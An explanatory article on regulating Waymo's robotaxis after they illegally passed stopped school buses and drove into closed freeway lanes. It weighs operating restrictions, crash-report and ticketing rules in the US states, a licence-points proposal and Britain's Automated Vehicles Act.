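A company or regulator can act before a fix exists by narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo did for floods and freeway construction. These restrictions work only if someone can predict where the dangerous situation will arise. They work well for school buses, because districts publish their stops and times, and Koopman notes that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. But rain can arrive before a flood alert does, and police can close a lane without warning. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo narrowed its operations on November 6, 2026, to keep cars away from closed freeway lanes, but that three more cars drove into one on November 9.

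Koopman also suggests that Waymo treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its lamps show. The software would still have to recognise a school bus, but it would no longer have to interpret its lamps. The cars would sometimes stop needlessly, for instance behind a bus parked outside a depot, but on most city streets this would be a minor drawback.

A rough estimate can help weigh the Austin school district's request that Waymo pause its cars during school hours. Waymo's cars there had 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the baseline for average human drivers. Suppose they drove 250,000 miles a week, a third of them during the hours covered by the request. If human drivers had covered that third instead, there would have been one more injury crash, usually a minor one, every four or five weeks. In that time the cars were illegally passing about seven buses. If hitting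 a child is 50 times as bad as an average injury crash, the pause was worth making if more than about 1 in 300 of those passes would hit a child. The 24 passes without a collision are too few to settle this, because the $3/n$ rule only puts the chance below about 12 per cent. Waymo's refusal was therefore not absurd. But avoiding the bus stops alone would have removed most of the danger while giving up much less driving, and there is no public sign that the company tried it.

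California's freeway ban has no fixed end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must first give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV's announcement doesn't specify how many of these situations the cars must handle without error. Without a required number, Waymo could offer a software update and a few weeks of good results as evidence, roughly what it had after the June recall.

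Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and Koopman proposed the same for driving near school buses. The Tempe crash showed how badly people supervise a machine that rarely fails, but an operator who only has to watch for school buses for a few hours a day would have an easier task than Uber's operator did. Paying these operators is a drawback for a company whose business depends on having no driver.

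### Reports and traffic tickets

A 2021 federal standing order requires companies to tell NHTSA about crashes involving automated driving systems. In June 2025 the agency loosened the order, giving companies five days to report the most serious crashes and exempting crashes with only slight property damage. The order has never required companies to report driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Yet according to the recall filing, Waymo's engineers were studying an increase in the rate of such events in October 2025, so the company had the kind of data that would let outsiders check a fix. A requirement to report how many stopped buses its cars met, and how many they passed, would add little to its work.

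The other federal changes of 2025 and 2026 mostly make deployment easier, and none of them requires testing what a car recognises. NHTSA opened an exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States, simplified the process for exempting cars without a steering wheel or pedals, and began rewriting standards that assume a human driver.

State law governs traffic tickets. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic rules, so Waymo has received citations in Austin. A 2025 Texas law also requires companies to have state authorisation to carry passengers without a driver, and the state can suspend that authorisation. California had no clear way to ticket a car with nobody in it. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they let it go and contacted the company.

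Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The law attaches no fine to the notice, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly trouble a company of Waymo's size. The notices are probably more useful as a record that the company doesn't control. Koopman proposes going further, with a system like the points on a human driver's licence, so that repeated violations of one kind would automatically bar the cars from that situation. Regulators would then not have to decide each time how many violations are too many. The threshold would have to allow for mileage, or the largest fleet would always reach it first, however well it drove.

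### A British comparison

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes both sides of the argument. It requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", the standard Koopman uses, and roads will be safer overall than without these vehicles. Separately from safety, a vehicle must have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction to qualify as self-driving, whether or not the infraction hurts anyone.

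Under that test, if Britain had a law against passing stopped school buses, an excellent crash record wouldn't excuse a car that kept breaking it. The regulator will be able to fine a company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend its authorisation. How strict the test is will depend on what "acceptably low" comes to mean, which isn't yet clear because the government plans to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.
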